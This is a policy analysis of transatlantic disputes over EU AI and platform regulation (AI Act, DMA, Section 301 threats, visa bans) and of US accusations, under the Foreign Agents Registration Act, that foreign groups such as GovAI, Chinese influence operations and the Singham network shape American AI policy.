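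The threshold works differently from Chile's tax, however. AI developers keep using more computing power, while the strength of pisco stays the same, so a fixed threshold applies to European companies as soon as they build larger models. One European developer is already among the twelve that have probably crossed it, according to a count Nagrath cites in the ITIF article on the Act's costs. The three governments also wanted lighter rules for every developer, which would have helped OpenAI at least as much as Mistral.

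The 2026 changes give critics better evidence of protectionism. Late technical standards explain much of the delay to the duties for high-risk AI systems, but until December 2027 the parts of the Act in force will fall more heavily on American companies than the complete law would.

It is also hard to find European producers that the Act protects. Mistral, the obvious candidate, wanted the Act paused. European firms that build products on American models gain a right to information about those models, but they are customers of the American laboratories, not competitors. On the evidence so far, therefore, unequal impact describes the AI Act best. Selective enforcement could change that, for example if the AI Office pursued OpenAI for a failing that it overlooked at Mistral.

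### What compliance costs

Nagrath argues mainly that the rules affect American companies more than others, although ITIF files the article under the keyword "Non-Tariff Attacks". The article extends the argument from chatbots to high-risk systems, which it says are largely American-built. It points to Palantir's police software in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and to an industry report on AI in European health care that lists twenty "key players", 65% of them with headquarters in the United States. For general-purpose models, it cites a survey in which more than 76% of German companies that use AI rely on American models, while 2% use DeepSeek and 1% use Qwen, both Chinese.

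The method is to infer who will bear the burden from market shares published elsewhere. This works reasonably well for general-purpose models but less well for health care, because a count of company names doesn't measure sales, and the list includes Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, which are better known for chips and cloud computing than for medical software. Many duties for high-risk systems also fall on the hospitals, banks and employers that use them, and in Europe most of those are European.

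A bigger gap is that Nagrath does not estimate compliance costs. Market shares can show that American companies will pay most of those costs, but not how large the costs are. ITIF also has an interest in the subject, since its donors have included Google, Microsoft and other large American technology companies. That is a reason to check its figures, most of which come from public sources.

Estimates of the AI Act's cost differ widely. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected the requirements to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, estimated the same year that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that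 had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this calculation applied costs meant for a minority of AI systems much too broadly.

Both figures predate the duties for general-purpose models. As a rough calculation, suppose Microsoft employed 100 people solely to comply with those duties, at $500,000 a year each. That would cost $50 million a year, or less than 0.4% of the $13 billion in annual AI revenue that Nagrath cites. The real staffing could be quite different, but salaries are unlikely to hold back a company of that size. The calculation leaves out delayed launches, changes to a model and uncertainty about what the AI Office will accept, which could cost more than salaries.

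### The largest possible fine

The ceiling for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was $403 billion, according to Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*. If the Commission counted the whole group's turnover, the calculation would be:

$403 billion × 0.03 = about $12.1 billion

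The Commission can impose such a fine only if it finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. The provider can then ask the EU's courts to reduce or cancel it.

The flat sum of €15 million matters more for smaller companies, because 3% of turnover reaches that amount only when turnover reaches €500 million. A European developer with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of 7.5% of turnover, two and a half times Alphabet's maximum rate. Lawmakers who wanted to spare European start-ups would probably not have chosen this formula.

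Nagrath's objection to counting worldwide turnover has some merit, but the EU used worldwide turnover in competition cases long before it regulated AI, and it has fined European companies heavily too. In 2016 the Commission fined a cartel of mostly European truck makers €2.9 billion, including about €1 billion for Daimler.

Fines also tend to be far below the ceiling. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, or about $1 billion, under the DMA. The 10% ceiling for a first offence would have allowed about $40 billion, though the smaller fine is still large enough to start a trade dispute.

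### Models that reached Europe late

If European rules kept American models out, European developers would face less competition at home. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It finds that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For Britain, the figure was 7%.

The researchers used public sources to find the most likely cause of each delay or missing release. They attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. They appear to have counted the EU and Britain separately, so a model released in neither would count as two cases.

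Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text models. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet Britain had fewer delays. The researchers attribute this to the EU enforcing its rules more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how they apply to language models. Companies may therefore care as much about how regulators behave as about the law itself.

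The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. This is limited support for the Act, because the duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years the study covers, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. A company unsure about those duties could have released its model and waited to see what happened. That has been riskier since August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, so the study does not show whether the Act will delay models from now on.

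The delays did little to protect European developers. The EU had to wait only once for the model that then ranked highest on a broad index of capabilities, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Its web app arrived 71 days late, but European developers could build on the model from the start. Delays became rarer over time, and between January and May 2026 no publicly released model came late to the EU or Britain. Some of the most capable models went only to selected organisations during those months, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The researchers suggest that American national security policy may now be a greater obstacle for Europeans than European regulation.

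The figures have other limits. All four companies are American, so the study cannot show whether European or Chinese developers had fewer releases delayed or withheld. A minor update counts as much as a major new model. Meta, which had about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU, raises the average. The researchers call their judgements about causes tentative and base them partly on companies' public statements. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulators for a delay when its product was not ready.

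The study's publisher is GovAI, the British-based research centre that Senator Ted Cruz accused in 2024 of improper foreign influence on American policy. The study supports American companies' complaints about European data protection law but places little of the blame on the AI Act.

### A stronger case against the Digital Markets Act

Most American complaints about protectionism concern the DMA, where the evidence of disguised discrimination is stronger. The law does not mention nationality either. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) lists the thresholds for becoming a gatekeeper: at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, plus a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American by ITIF's count. The only one based in the EU, Booking.com,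 has an American parent company.

Lawmakers' statements during the drafting of the DMA make these numbers look less accidental. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, the German politician who steered the law through the European Parliament, told the Financial Times that it should concentrate on the five largest companies, all of them American. He did not want to add a European company just to please President Biden. The DMA's list of services also leaves out music streaming, where the Swedish company Spotify leads.

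Europeans can reply that Schwab was describing where the problem was, and that a law about dominant platforms has to start with the largest ones. The Commission has also named China's ByteDance as a gatekeeper. Many of the businesses that complain about Google's search results or Apple's app store are themselves American, so the DMA does not simply move money from American companies to European ones. Still, an American official could reasonably cite Schwab's remarks as evidence of intent, and no evidence as clear has emerged about the AI Act.

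### How Section 301 works

The usual American answer to such rules is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The US Trade Representative (USTR), a member of the president's cabinet, runs the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) describes these steps:

1. **Opening the case.** A company or another interested party files a petition, and USTR has 45 days to decide whether to take it up. USTR can also start a case without a petition. Either way, it must publish a notice and invite public comments.
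2. **Talks.** USTR must ask the foreign government for consultations as soon as the case opens.
3. **Investigation.** A committee of officials from several agencies studies the comments, holds hearings and recommends what to do.
4. **Finding.** USTR decides, normally within twelve months, whether the practice burdens or restricts American commerce, including services and investment. It must act if the practice also breaks a trade agreement or is "unjustifiable". If the practice is only "unreasonable or discriminatory", USTR may choose whether to act.
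5. **Response.** USTR can impose tariffs, suspend trade concessions or negotiate a binding agreement. The measures end after four years unless someone asks to continue them and USTR reviews the case.

Under Section 301, USTR can find a practice "unreasonable" even if it breaks no international obligation, ITIF explains, as long as it is otherwise unfair and inequitable. Complainants do not have to prove serious injury. Washington could therefore put tariffs on the EU over a law that merely has an unequal impact, so a Section 301 finding would not establish that the law was protectionist in the ordinary sense.

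Trump came to rely on Section 301 in 2026, after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026), a briefing by an American law firm, shows how quickly the process can move. In a case against sixty economies over goods made with forced labour, USTR reached its findings 82 days after opening the case. The tariffs, set at 10% for the EU, took effect on 24 July, hours after USTR made them final.

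Brazil offers a precedent for US tariffs over digital rules. USTR opened a case in July 2025 on the president's direct instructions, found against Brazil in June 2026 and imposed a 25% tariff, with many exemptions, the following month. The case covered digital trade and electronic payments, but also ethanol, corruption and illegal deforestation, so it is impossible to tell how large a tariff the digital complaints alone would have led to.

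### The threats of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the EU had heard many such threats. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum against "foreign extortion" of American companies that named the DMA and the DSA, according to Agence Europe's *Trump administration aggravates tensions with EU over digital regulations*. When USTR threatened European service companies that December, it named Spotify, SAP, Siemens, DHL and Mistral as examples, TechInformed reports. USTR listed Mistral as a European company with American customers, and complained about lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives in general. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on any country that taxed the digital services of American companies, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026).

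In April 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, confirmed that US and EU officials were discussing the DMA, and he thought this was a first. In a June paper, ITIF preferred a negotiated solution and treated a Section 301 case as a last resort.

In a letter reported by Reuters on 21 July, 25 Republican members of Congress urged Trump to use "all available tools", including Section 301, if talks did not produce results quickly. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that the letter concentrated on the DMA. The lawmakers objected to Google's impending fine and to the likely inclusion of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, when European and Chinese competitors would not be covered. They also asked why Apple, Meta and Amazon were gatekeepers when the Chinese shopping platforms Temu and AliExpress were not. *US lawmakers press Trump to open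 trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the DSA as a second target.

The Commission fined Google two days later for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers on Google Play. Greer replied the same day that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire", according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He also complained that Google's fines added up to more than 2% of the EU's budget. This amounts to accusing Europe of raising money from American companies. The complaint may be fair, but it differs from an accusation of protectionism, since a fine can raise revenue without helping any European competitor.

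On 24 July Trump wrote that "we will immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" into the "robbing" of American companies. Hallam (2026) notes in *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* that Trump falsely described the fines as unexplained. Trump also predicted that the penalties would be "entirely reversed", but an American tariff alone cannot do that, because only the Commission or the EU's courts can cancel a European fine.

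None of the fines could have come from the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission could not enforce until nine days after Trump's post.

AI entered the dispute indirectly. In his statement, Greer attacked two other DMA decisions, on Google's Android and its search service, as forced technology transfer. They appear to result from proceedings that the Commission opened in January 2026, partly to let rival AI assistants use the same Android features as Google's Gemini and to consider whether chatbot developers should get access to Google's search data. OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit from this as much as Mistral, so an AI rule that heavily burdens one American company can still help others.

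### What followed

The Commission's chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, welcomed the chance of talks but said that the EU would preserve its regulatory "autonomy", according to Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026). EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the suspension of its trade measures against the United States in early August. The Commission evidently did not want to escalate. By contrast, ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) welcomed Trump's announcement on the day he made it.

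But a post by the president does not open an investigation. When USTR began investigating German medicine prices in June 2026, it asked Germany for consultations and set a comment deadline and a hearing date. It took no similar steps on European digital rules in the next three months. In August Covington described an investigation of the fines only as something USTR might do. The Congressional Research Service's list, updated on 2 November, contains six investigations since Trump returned to office, none about EU digital rules.

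Washington seems to have used both existing tariffs and the prospect of new ones as bargaining tools. In October it repeated a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). That demand concerned competition law. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) shows that American pressure in August had concerned environmental and human rights rules for supply chains.

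USTR's Section 301 findings of November 2026 are separate from the case that Trump had announced, though the two are easy to confuse. USTR (2026) found that fourteen economies had unreasonable policies on "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing, meaning factories that can produce far more than their markets need. The EU was among the sixteen economies that USTR had been investigating since March. The findings do not concern AI, online platforms or technology fines, so any resulting tariffs should not count as retaliation for digital rules.

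An investigation of "digital discrimination" was still to come on 27 November, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), which summarises a Politico article. By then some European leaders had become less cautious and were considering an EU-wide levy on digital companies with worldwide turnover above €750 million, including Google, Meta and Amazon. Ireland and Malta opposed the levy, while Germany was open to it. An unnamed European diplomat asked what Europe had to lose, since the Americans were not letting up anyway.

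The phrase "digital discrimination" is broad enough for USTR to apply it to the AI Act. The Act's large fines and its effect on American laboratories would make it an obvious addition, even though it has played a minor part in the trade complaints so far. USTR would find it easier to show that the Act burdens American commerce than that Europeans wrote it to protect their own companies.

### Visa bans

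The US government has also punished individual Europeans. On 23 December 2025, it imposed visa bans on five people, whom Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of pressing American platforms to suppress American opinions. They were Thierry Breton; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed, who was living legally in the United States, sued, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

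The accusation was censorship, and it would make little sense as a complaint about protectionism, because the four campaigners had no competing products to protect. Breton's case is more complicated because, as commissioner for the internal market, he was also responsible for the AI Act while the EU negotiated it. But American officials objected to his work on the DSA, especially an August 2024 letter reminding Elon Musk of X's duties under that law, which he sent shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on the platform. Officials at the AI Office now enforce a different law against some of the same companies, and they have reason to wonder whether they could be targeted too.

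## Claims that foreign organisations are steering American AI policy

The disputes over tariffs and visa bans began with what Europeans did in Europe, but some American politicians also accuse foreigners of shaping America's own rules. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz accused a British research centre of promoting heavier AI regulation in Washington. In 2026 other Republicans accused China of stirring up opposition to American data centres. In both cases they asked the Justice Department to consider whether the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) applied.

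### What FARA requires

Congress passed FARA in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda, hoping that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would discourage it, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*. The law allows people to speak for a foreign government but requires them to tell the public that they are doing so.

Under the statute, which appears in full in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, a person has to register when four conditions hold and no exemption applies:

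1. There is a foreign principal. Foreign governments and political parties count, and so does any company, charity or other body with its legal seat or main place of business abroad. Most individuals outside the United States count too, including American citizens whose permanent home is in another country.
2. Someone acts as an agent. Employees and representatives count, as does anyone who acts at the principal's "order, request, or under the direction or control". The instructions can also come from an intermediary, such as an American group that the principal finances in major part.
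3. The agent does political work inside the United States. This covers any attempt to influence federal officials, or any section of the public, on American domestic or foreign policy. Public relations, fundraising and meetings with federal agencies can count as well.
4. The agent does this work for the principal or in its interests.

*Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty First Century*, by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that an agent need not be paid. Foreign money alone does not make someone an agent, because the person must also have acted on the principal's behalf. The word "request" causes the most difficulty. In a 1982 ruling on an American group that raised money for Irish republicans, a federal appeals court placed its meaning somewhere between a command and a plea. On that reading, a person who writes to Congress because she agrees with a foreign government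 is not its agent, but she may be if she writes because its embassy asked her to.

Several FARA exemptions matter for AI policy. One covers people engaged only in genuine "religious, scholastic, academic, or scientific pursuits", but under Justice Department regulations it does not apply to anyone who also does political work for the foreign principal. Another covers private, nonpolitical trade, so selling a French company's software does not require registration. A related clause exempts activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". Agents of foreign companies, charities and individuals can also avoid FARA by registering under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires less detail. That exemption would be available to Mistral's lobbyist in Washington but not to a lobbyist for the French government.

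A new agent has ten days to register. The agent must disclose contracts, income, spending, officers and employees, and update the filing every six months. The agent must also label material for the public as the work of a foreign principal and file copies with the Justice Department. A wilful violation can lead to up to five years in prison.

### Cruz's letter about GovAI

On 21 November 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the British organisation that later published the study of delayed model releases. He wrote that European governments "have now moved to regulate within the United States, too", according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. He thought GovAI had broken FARA by not registering.

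His evidence comes from extracts that the Senate Commerce Committee published and from a summary by the law firm Wiley, *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). The facts bear on different parts of the law:

| What Cruz pointed to | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI is a British organisation, and its director, Ben Garfinkel, lives in Britain | GovAI is a foreign principal | Whether GovAI acts for anyone else |
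| The American branch is a "shell subsidiary" with a "virtual office" | The British parent controls the branch | Whether the branch did any political work |
| GovAI sent comments to the White House science office, NIST and a telecoms agency | Political activity | Whether anyone did this work inside the United States |
| GovAI spoke at a Senate AI forum, and its staff lobbied in Washington | Political activity, some of it inside the United States | Whether anyone but GovAI was behind it |
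| GovAI co-hosted a San Francisco conference with AISI and does joint research with it | Close contact with a British government body | Whether that body directed or paid for political work |
| A NIST draft on the misuse of AI models cited GovAI several times | GovAI's research reached American officials | Whether GovAI was anyone's agent |

Cruz called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that it should register. But FARA requires agents to register, not principals. A British charity that shares its own opinions with Americans is a foreign principal, and its nationality alone does not make it an agent. To show that GovAI is an agent, Cruz would have to name a foreign principal that it acts for. The British government is the only plausible candidate in his letter.

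The case that GovAI acted as AISI's agent is weak. The conference, on safety frameworks for advanced AI, began on the day the Network of government testing institutes ended its first meeting in the same city. The timing and location show coordination, and AISI plainly wanted an audience of American officials and companies. But two organisations can run a conference as partners. Showing agency would require more, such as an email in which AISI asked GovAI to press American officials for a particular rule. In the published extracts, Cruz cites neither such a request nor British government funding. GovAI has also received large grants from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, so its funding doesn't fit a simple account of foreign influence.

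The NIST citations are even weaker evidence, because American officials chose what to cite and could have cited the same research if GovAI had never sent anyone to Washington. Cruz expected companies to treat the draft as a regulatory framework, though NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance. The citations do show that GovAI had influence, which is what worries Cruz politically, but FARA regulates influence only when someone exercises it as an agent.

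Wiley describes another, legally stronger version of the argument, in which the British parent is the principal and the American branch is the agent. The same reasoning could apply to an employee who flies in from Britain to lobby a senator, because she works for a foreign organisation and is in the United States trying to change federal policy on its behalf. The statute does not require a foreign government to be involved.

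Her best defences would be the exemptions, though the academic one would probably fail once she started lobbying. She might be able to register as an ordinary lobbyist instead, or argue that research on dangerous AI serves Americans as much as Britons. The Justice Department's response to that argument is hard to predict. In 2025 the department was pursuing an aggressive new interpretation of an exemption that many businesses and nonprofits rely on, according to Venable's *From Low Priority to High Stakes Executive Action* (2025), another law firm's briefing.

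Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that people who work for a British research centre speak for that centre, not that a foreign government steers American policy. The same reading would cover staff from Amnesty International's London headquarters who lobby Congress about the death penalty. Britain's own register of foreign influence, which opened in July 2025, is narrower because its rules on political work apply to people acting for foreign powers, not to everyone who works for a foreign charity.

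Cruz also wrote that GovAI seemed to focus on "left-wing social policy", because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. FARA does not distinguish between left-wing and right-wing policy, so this has no bearing on whether anyone had to register.

### Treaties and foreign offices

In the letter, Cruz objected not only to GovAI but also to the EU's technology office in San Francisco and AISI's plan to open one there. FARA offers little recourse against either office, because it exempts accredited diplomats and, under certain conditions, other foreign officials whose status and duties are on record at the State Department. Congress left the conduct of these officials to be handled mainly through diplomacy.

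Cruz also complained that Biden had not sent the Senate the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty the United States signed on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Parties to the treaty promise that AI used by public authorities will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The treaty is a poor example of Europeans dictating to the United States. The United States took part in the negotiations as an observer, and the text lets each country decide how to deal with risks from private companies, a flexibility that American negotiators reportedly wanted, so influence ran in both directions. Whether the president should have submitted the treaty to the Senate is a matter between the president and Congress. American diplomats act for their own government when they sign a treaty, not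 as foreign agents.

### GovAI's answer and the silence afterwards

GovAI told FedScoop that it was "a strictly independent organisation" committed to transparency, and that it would cooperate with the authorities if required. This answers the suggestion that the British government directs it, but not the narrower legal question of whether GovAI's employees should have registered for their work in Washington.

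Cruz had asked the Justice Department to produce any registration papers and its correspondence with GovAI by 12 December 2024. The department did not immediately respond to FedScoop. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which defends the legal freedom of charities and campaigners, keeps a running list of such letters, *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*. The list gives no outcome for Cruz's letter. No FARA charge against GovAI was publicly known by early December 2026.

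This silence does not settle whether Cruz's argument had merit. His party took control of the Justice Department in January 2025 and he became chairman of his committee, so officials would have been receptive to a strong case. But on her first day in office, in February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, a change that Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* examines. A British charity that had merely failed to register would not have met that standard.

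### Chinese accounts on ChatGPT and X

The accusations against China are more serious because they involve a hostile government and, in some cases, deception. They are also easy to exaggerate, since a foreign operation may reach no one, or may reach people without changing their opinions or government decisions.

The strongest evidence is in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on 10 June 2026. OpenAI could read what the operators had typed into ChatGPT, and it banned two groups of accounts that it believed came from China.

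OpenAI called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members wrote their requests in Chinese, hid their location and asked for comments and comic strips in English. The material blamed data centres for raising families' electricity bills. Fake accounts on X then posted it with links to genuine news about electricity auctions. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The group also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

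The second group mostly produced comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. Its members asked for cartoons that showed Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user described its accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated posts. OpenAI could not establish which institution the group's members worked for. Related accounts on X spread the false claim that ChatGPT had exposed its users' data.

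This is good evidence that the operations existed, although OpenAI is less certain about who ordered them. There is almost no evidence that they reached anyone. Most of the posts got little or no visible response. OpenAI placed the activity in Category One, the lowest of six levels, meaning it stayed on one platform and did not spread. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also says the campaigns do not appear to have been effective.

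OpenAI needs data centres and was a target, so it had reasons to make the threat look large. That makes its finding of little impact more credible, but the finding covers only the operations OpenAI could see. Chinese operators also run Chinese models on their own computers, as OpenAI notes, and it has no access to those requests.

At a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on 15 September, Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, testified that X had disclosed about 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China in August. According to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026), he said that about 200 of them, or one in every thousand, carried messages against American data centres. This confirms that somebody was trying to influence opinion on the subject, but the number of accounts does not show how many real people read the posts,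 and most of the accounts evidently posted about other subjects.

Lyman also described a double standard in Chinese state media, which warn Americans about AI's energy demands while Beijing pays up to half of the energy costs of data centres in China. This hypocrisy is worth exposing, but it does not make the warnings false, and Americans could notice their electricity bills without Chinese coverage.

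### The Singham network

Neville Roy Singham is an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing organisations in the United States. The claims about him deserve more attention than the fake accounts because those organisations have real members who can attend a county meeting.

On 18 May and 29 June 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute published reports on foreign influence over the AI debate. Rep. Gooden's office (2026) summarises both in a letter to the Justice Department. The May report covered Chinese and Russian state media and the foreign-linked money behind some nonprofits that oppose AI infrastructure. The June report focused on the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which the institute called "the political arm of the Singham network" and accused of leading a nationwide campaign against the AI supply chain.

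At the September hearing Lyman linked the network to 21 campaigns in 14 states, which he said had contributed to ten moratoriums on data centres, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects. He estimated that about $23.6 billion of investment had been delayed or cut.

There is little doubt that these campaigns exist, since they involve known American groups, and activists who speak at public meetings certainly reach an audience. It is harder to show that they "contributed" to the outcome, because activists tend to go where residents are already angry. To show that the network changed a decision, Lyman would need to estimate what the local board would have done without it, perhaps by comparing the 21 places with similar ones that the network ignored. IANS reports no such comparison in his testimony. The $23.6 billion therefore measures the size of the disputed projects more than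 the activists' influence.

Who directs the network is disputed. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, called the Chinese government its "ultimate paymaster" in a June letter. Singham told The New York Times in 2023 that he took no instructions from any government or political party. According to Gooden's letter, Fox News reported in late June 2026 that the Justice Department had begun a grand jury investigation of his funding of left-wing groups. Such an investigation lets prosecutors demand documents and testimony, but it is not a charge.

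FARA might apply to the network even if Singham is telling the truth. An American citizen whose permanent home is in Shanghai can be a foreign principal in his own right. If he asked an American group to campaign against data centres and it did so in his interests, the group might have to register even if there were no proof that Beijing was involved. FARA would be much less likely to cover a donation to a group that already opposed data centres. Its definition of political activity also concerns the policies of the United States, so a campaign aimed only at a county zoning board might fall outside it.

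Another witness at the hearing, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, said that Beijing "cannot simply command" an American university, company or activist, and has to cultivate relationships instead. If so, much of China's influence may not involve the kind of specific request that FARA requires.

### What Americans already thought

The available polling suggests that opposition to data centres is far too widespread for these operations to explain. *AI Critics Foreign Agents Under New DOJ Warning* (Mills, 2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. Gallup conducted the poll two months before the first Bitcoin Policy Institute report. Residents of Prince William County, Virginia, were already fighting a very large data centre development in 2022 and 2023.

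Posts that almost nobody saw cannot have persuaded most of a country, although a poll can't show where an opinion came from and a foreign campaign could still matter in a close local vote. It is more likely that, as OpenAI describes, Chinese operators took up complaints that Americans already had. Lyman accepts much of this. He told the subcommittee that "two things can be true at once": there is a foreign campaign, and Americans have genuine concerns. He warned against treating every opponent of a data centre as part of the campaign.

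### Letters to the Justice Department

Members of Congress were less careful with the distinction. In early June, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centres. Within days, Cotton wrote to Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, to ask for a full investigation and complain that nobody in Singham's network had faced FARA charges, according to *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026). Fox News covered the letter in *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026) on the morning of 10 June, the same day OpenAI published its findings.

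Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House members wrote to Blanche on 21 July. Their letter cites OpenAI's report as a reason to ask how far foreigners "may be shaping these debates", but omits OpenAI's conclusion that the posts went almost unnoticed. They asked the department to check whether any organisation that lobbies or campaigns on AI infrastructure or chip exports should register under FARA, a request that covers far more groups than Singham's.

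Members of Congress have long written letters like these. ICNL's list goes back to 2018 and includes letters from both parties, although Republicans wrote most of the recent ones. Singham's name appeared in letters about China, Gaza protests and protests against immigration enforcement long before it appeared in one about AI. In 2020, Gooden asked whether environmental groups were taking Russian or Chinese money. A House committee had investigated several environmental groups in 2018, and its inquiry ended when Democrats took control of the committee the following year.

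Suspicions raised in such letters are sometimes confirmed. In May 2020 Senator Robert Menendez, a Democrat, asked whether the former congressman David Rivera should have registered for work connected to Venezuela. Prosecutors alleged that Rivera had secretly taken millions of dollars to lobby American officials for Venezuelan interests. A jury convicted him on FARA and money-laundering charges in May 2026, according to Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*. The case involved a paying client, a hidden contract and meetings with officials, and nothing comparable is publicly known about GovAI or the opponents of data centres.

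### The Justice Department's warning

On 16 September 2026, a day after the House hearing, the Justice Department issued a press release about the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. It covered FARA and section 951, a criminal statute that applies to people who act for foreign governments without notifying the attorney general. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* explains that section 951 cases usually involve conduct close to spying, while FARA also covers agents of private foreign principals and is mainly a disclosure law.

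Klippenstein, a journalist critical of the administration, interprets the release as a threat to critics of AI. He writes that it told "citizens and noncitizens" to notify the government if they further a foreign power's "goals" in any public activity, including demonstrations. Two days earlier, in his post about a conspiracy against AI and data centres, Trump had told "Treasonists" and "Traitors" to beware. Mills goes further and reports that the department threatened AI and data centre critics with criminal liability.

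The release supports a weaker claim than that. Klippenstein acknowledges that the department identified no specific protests. In the passage that Wiley quotes, the duty to disclose arises when a person acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government", and the department recognised that the First Amendment protects free speech. Someone who opposes a data centre for her own reasons has no duty to register, even if the Chinese government welcomes her opposition. A press release cannot change that, because only Congress can amend the statute.

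The timing still gives critics of AI a reason for concern. The president had called them traitors, members of his party had asked for FARA investigations, and the Justice Department then reminded the public of the penalties that week. The Just Security podcast *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026) calls the announcement "unusual". Wiley thought it might signal more enforcement. No prosecution over AI advocacy was publicly known by early December.

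The warning also followed a change in policy. Bondi had narrowed criminal enforcement of FARA in February 2025, but that September NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, directed investigators to use it again. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) says the memorandum's targets include nongovernmental organisations and Americans with close ties to foreign governments, citizens or foundations. In August 2026 the Justice Department said it planned to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms often use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward With Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). It gave no date for the final rules. Depending on what they contain, foreign companies could find it easier to lobby on AI while nonprofits face closer scrutiny.

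On 23 September two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the tax authorities to examine nonprofits that they linked to China, as Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. Conservative lawyers had already explained the appeal of this approach over prosecution under FARA. Revoking a group's tax exemption does not require a criminal conviction. In a FARA case, defendants can invoke the First Amendment, and prosecutors must prove that the accused knew they were breaking the law, which Zack Smith of the Heritage Foundation described to Fox News as "a very high standard".

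### Disclosure and free speech

Civil-liberties groups object to FARA itself as well as to its use against critics of AI. ICNL's *Foreign Agents Registration Act* accepts that governments want to protect their politics from foreign interference, but calls the law overly broad and vague and says that officials have repeatedly used it against nonprofits and activists. If a Canadian environmental charity asked a volunteer in Ohio to organise a petition to Congress for a pause on new data centres, all four conditions might hold, even though the volunteer would earn nothing and no government would be involved.

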